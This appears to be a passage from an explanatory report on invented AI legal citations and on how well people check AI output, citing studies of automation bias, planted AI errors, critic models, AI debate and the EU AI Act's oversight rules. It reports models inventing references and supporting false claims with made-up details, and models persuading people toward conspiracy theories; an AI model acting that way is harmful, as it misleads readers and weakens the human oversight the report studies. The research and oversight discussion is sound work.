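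American judges have also issued more than 100 orders of their own, ranging from bans on AI-written filings to requirements to disclose AI use, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025). A 2026 court rule quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". That wording covers the first two faults but does not clearly cover the third. Federal appeals courts have taken different approaches to certification. Vaquill reports that the Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule and declined to adopt it, while the Ninth Circuit imposed certification for two years on a single firm it had sanctioned.

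Penalties vary just as much. In American cases with a recorded payment by lawyers, the median was $3,000, but the total in Couvrette v. Wisnovsky was $110,204. The Ninth Circuit suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months and said it might have been more lenient if they had admitted using AI when they corrected their filing. In Canada, 42% of cases ended in a warning and 35% had no recorded sanction, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026).

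There is little evidence that any of this has reduced the errors. *Who Checks the Citations?* recounts that courts have raised penalties because lighter ones didn't deter people. American cases rose from 526 in all of 2025 to 574 in the first half of 2026, according to Legal Reader, and Canadian cases rose from 104 in 2025 to 146 in the first nine months of 2026.

Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports newer, more hopeful research in which cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Better checking could explain the fall, but so could delays in recording cases. At the end of 2025, Charlotin's database held about 712 decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). In October 2026, *Commit or Abstain?* counted 2,203 in a public tracker, of which 1,264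 were from 2026 and 939 from earlier years. If that tracker is Charlotin's, more than 200 of the earlier decisions were added after the end of 2025. Similar delays would make the counts for the most recent quarters too low. Even if the fall is real, finding out which measure worked would require comparing courts that adopted it with similar courts that didn't.

Professional duties also don't cover most of the people involved, who represent themselves and so have no licence to lose and often no access to a legal database. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) lists a proposal that would apply to everyone, which is that anyone who cites an unpublished case must attach a copy. A government could similarly require a copy of every source in its consultancy contracts. Someone would still have to compare the copies with an official record, because the lawyers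 in Mata v. Avianca supplied copies of invented cases.

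## How well people check what an AI tells them

Requiring a person to check an AI's work helps only if that person notices the errors. In a survey cited by Suzgun and colleagues, about a third of American adults who use chatbots for news said they find it hard to tell what is true.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. It leads to two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission. An editor makes an error of commission by printing that Adler is prime minister because a chatbot wrote it, despite having read that Benson is. Leaving a false claim in an article because an automatic checker didn't flag it is an error of omission.

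### Reading an explanation or reading the sources

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) paid 80 online workers to judge 20 claims each as true or false. Half the claims were false, and all came from a collection that other people had written to be as misleading as possible. One group saw only the claims. A second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs found by a search program, and a third saw a short explanation, with a verdict, that ChatGPT had written from those paragraphs. A fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation, and a fifth saw two ChatGPT explanations arguing opposite sides.

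Workers who saw only the claims judged 59% of them correctly. Those shown the passages got 73% right, and those shown the explanation got 74%. Workers with the explanation took one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for those with the passages. But ChatGPT's verdict was wrong on 22% of the claims. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements separately for claims where ChatGPT was right and where it was wrong.

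| What the workers saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61 | 49 |
| Passages | 79 | 54 |
| Explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Passages and explanation | 87 | 43 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73 | 56 |

When ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, workers judged claims less accurately than if they had guessed at random. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they don't seem to have suspected a problem. If they had copied ChatGPT's verdict every time, they would have scored 78%, slightly more than they did, because they rejected about ten correct verdicts and eight wrong ones per 100 claims.

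If the model's verdict is right with probability a, and readers behave as these workers did, their expected accuracy is

with an explanation: 0.87a + 0.35(1 − a)

with passages: 0.79a + 0.54(1 − a).

The two are equal when a is about 0.70. The study used GPT-3.5. Current models would probably be accurate enough on such claims for explanations to give the better average, but the reader would still be worse off with an explanation whenever the model was wrong.

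When workers did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41%) was that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT labeled as false a claim about where Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried, then gave details that confirmed it. If a model writes more consistently, readers lose this clue, but the explanation may still be wrong.

ChatGPT's fact-checks were even less useful for news headlines. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them false. Some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5 or by people. For those asked whether they believed each headline, the researchers measured

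discernment = share of true headlines believed − share of false headlines believed.

Fact-checks by people raised readers' discernment between true and false headlines by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. ChatGPT correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines, but it confirmed only three of the 20 true ones, labelled four false and gave uncertain answers on 13. Belief in the four true headlines it labelled false fell by 13 points. Belief in the two false headlines on which it gave uncertain answers rose by 9 points, perhaps because readers took the uncertainty as a sign that the story was plausible.

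A chatbot with web search would confirm far more of the true headlines, so the overall result is out of date. How people respond to a wrong or uncertain verdict may have changed less. When participants could choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact-checks, those who looked were more likely to believe false headlines, even ones it had labelled false. That may be because the people who chose to look already differed from those who didn't.

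### Checks that take seconds

People may skip a check because it would take too long, but they also skip easy ones. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but one addition shows that the total would then be $1.20.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) describes three experiments with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the first, 359 people worked on seven puzzles each, some alone and some with a chatbot they could consult. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to confidently give the tempting wrong answer to about half of the puzzles.

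People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, though they consulted it on only about half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Having the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But the 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer without it. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

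People rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers when they were motivated to be accurate. In the third experiment, some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. Few people who check documents for a living get such quick feedback. A lawyer, for example, may not learn about a false citation until months later, if at all.

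### Professionals

People who use AI at work have more relevant knowledge than these participants and more to lose. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked 319 of them for real examples of using it. The respondents reported thinking critically in 59% of the 936 examples. Critical thinking included adjusting the tone of an email or improving a prompt, so the share in which they checked facts is probably lower. In their written answers, 114 people mentioned comparing the output with an outside source, and 23 mentioned checking references the AI supplied.

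For each extra point of confidence in the AI, the odds that a respondent reported critical thinking were about half as high (e^−0.69 ≈ 0.50). For each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task, the odds were about 30% higher (e^0.26 ≈ 1.30). These are correlations between self-reports. Some respondents may have trusted the AI on tasks it does well, where checking less is reasonable.

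Trials in medicine measure behaviour directly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

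The physicians with the altered advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. If that entire drop in correct diagnoses came from the three altered cases, they still chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of those. So the course didn't fully protect them, but they were far from accepting all the altered advice.

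*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

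Other trials suggest that people can also rely on a model too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it lost accuracy by making too little use of good advice. More suspicion would probably have made them less accurate, although it would have helped in the Pakistani trial.

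*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients that compared notes from doctors who had help from a chatbot called PreA with notes from doctors who didn't. A classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets, which is good evidence that the doctors weren't adopting the chatbot's assessments wholesale. This doesn't show how many of the chatbot's mistakes they would have caught, because the two sets could be similar overall even if doctors occasionally copied an error from the chatbot.

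### Why a better system can be harder to check

In the experiments with puzzles, claims, mammograms and written cases, the AI was wrong on between a fifth and a half of the items where errors could occur, so people who check sources soon find a mistake. If a system is wrong once in 200 answers, they open 199 sound sources for every faulty one and have good reason to feel that checking is wasted effort. People who search X-ray images of luggage for weapons also miss a larger share of them when weapons are rare.

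The checker also gets less practice. Lee and colleagues cite Bainbridge's old observation that machines take over the routine work and leave people the exceptions, which the routine work used to prepare them for. Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. The remaining errors may also be subtler. In ClashEval, language models rejected a dose ten times too high more readily than one 50% too high, and a tired reader may well do the same.

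None of the trials above varied how often the AI was wrong, so they can't show how steeply detection falls. The effect on the final text depends on both numbers:

errors that get through = error rate × share of errors the checker misses.

Suppose a system gets 10% of its claims wrong and the checker misses 30% of the errors. Then 3% of the claims are wrong in the finished text. A better system gets only 2% wrong, but the checker relaxes and misses 70%, so 1.4% are wrong. The better system is still an improvement. But a very careful checker who missed only 10% of the first system's errors would have let through just 1%, and would do worse with the better system if that care slipped as far. (All these rates are invented.)

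### Forty references

Suppose an AI drafts a report with 40 references, and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The expected number of wrong references is 40 × 0.05 = 2, and

P(at least one wrong) = 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%.

A reviewer short of time might check ten at random. If exactly two of the 40 are wrong, the chance that both are among the 30 unchecked ones is

(30/40) × (29/39) = 56%.

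So the reviewer will probably find nothing and might conclude that the list is sound. The reviewer would have to check 27 references for a 90% chance of finding at least one of the two, and 38, almost the whole list, for a 90% chance of finding both.

Checking every reference can also miss errors. If the reviewer recognises a bad reference 70% of the time, a full check has a 1 − 0.7² = 51% chance of missing at least one of the two bad references.

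Checking a small sample is therefore a poor way to remove invented references from a list, but a reasonable way to decide whether to trust the list. If a reader checks ten of 40 references and finds one invented, that is a strong reason to check the other 30 or send the report back. Finding none is much weaker evidence that the list can be trusted.

### When checking costs more than doing the work

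Using an AI saves time only if

prompting + checking + average time spent on corrections < doing the work oneself.

Some tasks are slow to do but quick to check, such as solving the bat-and-ball puzzle or finding a half-remembered quotation. A summary takes longer to check, because the user has to read the source to find out whether anything important was left out. Suppose reading a long report takes 90 minutes and writing a summary takes another 30. If an AI writes the summary after five minutes of prompting, and the user then reads the report and spends ten minutes on corrections, the total is 105 minutes instead of 120. The user can save more time only by not checking for omissions.

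In a study by Si and colleagues, workers who had both the passages and ChatGPT's explanation took 2.7 minutes to check each claim, slightly longer than the 2.5 minutes taken by those who had only the passages. The explanation made no statistically significant difference to their accuracy, whether ChatGPT was right or wrong.

People also seem to check an AI's answers less when checking is harder. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users become more likely to defer to an AI's output as it becomes harder to confirm independently. Caution requires the opposite, though deferring may be a rational use of time when little depends on the answer.

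Whether a particular check is worth the time depends on the harm it could prevent. If an item is wrong with probability p, the checker would catch the error with probability d, and an uncaught error costs L, then the check pays if

p × d × L > cost of the check.

If a claim has a 5% chance of being wrong and a six-minute check catches 90% of errors, the check is worthwhile only when an error would do more harm than losing 133 minutes of work. An error in a private reading list would do less harm than that, and an invented precedent in a court filing would do far more. Microsoft Research suggests, based on a survey, that people already work roughly this way, reviewing more thoroughly when the stakes are high. But they can misjudge the stakes, and the person harmed by an error is often not the one who would have to check for it.

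### Designs that might help

A system can show the source passage beside the answer. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, workers who saw passages were much less likely to be misled than workers who saw an explanation, but they had to read up to ten paragraphs. A single quoted passage would be quicker to read, but it has to come straight from the source. Workers said they found ChatGPT's explanations especially convincing when the explanations quoted the passages, even when the quotes or the reasoning were wrong. The passage also has to contain the necessary evidence. The search program found all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims, and accuracy was lower on the rest.

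If the marks were reliable, marking uncertain answers would direct readers' attention to the ones that most need checking. But a model that is confidently wrong about an outdated fact would leave it unmarked. Readers can also misunderstand a mark, as the rise in belief in the two "unsure" headlines suggests. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* registers a trial of more explicit marks, begun in January 2026. Physicians using ChatGPT-5.1 see the model's general accuracy, then a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The trial uses planted errors to test whether the signals lead physicians to reject bad advice.

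An organisation can also check the references most likely to be wrong. Suppose that ten of the 40 references are to obscure sources and each has a 15% chance of being wrong, while each of the other 30 has a chance of about 1.7%. The expected number of errors is still two, but checking the ten obscure references would find 1.5 on average, whereas checking ten at random would find 0.5. These figures are calculated from assumed error rates, not measured in an experiment, and the gain disappears if the organisation is wrong about which references are risky.

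A second model can act as a critic and flag doubtful references for a person to check. For example, if a critic flags 80% of wrong references and 10% of sound ones, then on a list of 40 with two wrong it would flag 5.4 on average, of which 1.6 would be wrong. The reviewer would check about five references instead of 40 and find most of the errors. But the critic may make the same mistakes as the first model, as the section on fact-checking describes, and a reviewer who trusts it will probably not look at the 34 or 35 references it passed, which would be another case of automation bias.

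Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after two AI advisers argued opposite sides than after consulting one adviser. Si and colleagues' two-sided explanations similarly raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when the single explanation was wrong. When the single explanation was right, the two-sided version lowered accuracy from 87% to 73%, because workers also saw a persuasive case for the wrong answer.

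Workers who read two-sided explanations, however, did no better than those who read source passages. Many who read both sides chose the one that seemed more convincing, and ChatGPT could support a false claim with an invented detail, such as a baseball manager's place in the all-time rankings.

Research on conspiracy theories gives another reason not to rely on the stronger argument. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a theory they were unsure about with a model told to argue for or against it. The models could shift average belief substantially in both directions, and arguing for the truth gave no consistent advantage. Each participant heard only one side, and later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments, so hearing the other side does help. A debate in which each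 side must quote passages that the judge can look up would probably be safer than one decided by argument alone.

Task design also affects how well people check AI answers. Lee and colleagues cite experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong AI advice if they had to wait before seeing it. Together with the effect of pay and feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, this suggests that employers could improve checking by having staff commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, occasionally inserting known errors, and promptly telling staff which ones they missed.

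### What European law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

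High-risk systems include AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices, and AI for listed purposes, such as selecting job applicants, scoring exams and assessing creditworthiness. A general chatbot that answers a question about the news isn't normally covered. A tool intended to help judges research the law can be covered, but the same kind of tool sold to lawyers or consultants generally isn't. Article 14 therefore would not have applied to most of the invented references in the previous section.

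The duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The experiments suggest that people can meet parts of this standard. The physicians in Pakistan were free to ignore ChatGPT's advice and often did when it was wrong. Awareness of automation bias is a weaker safeguard, since those physicians had trained in evaluating AI output and still lost 14 points. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, so an organisation could formally comply with a trained person, a clear screen and an override button without knowing whether that person would notice a wrong recommendation. It could test this by planting errors, as the researchers did.

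For systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces, the article also requires, with some exceptions, that at least two people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If two people each miss 30% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, 9% get through. But both are looking at the same two faces, which the system picked because they look alike, so they will often make the same mistakes and more than 9% will get through.
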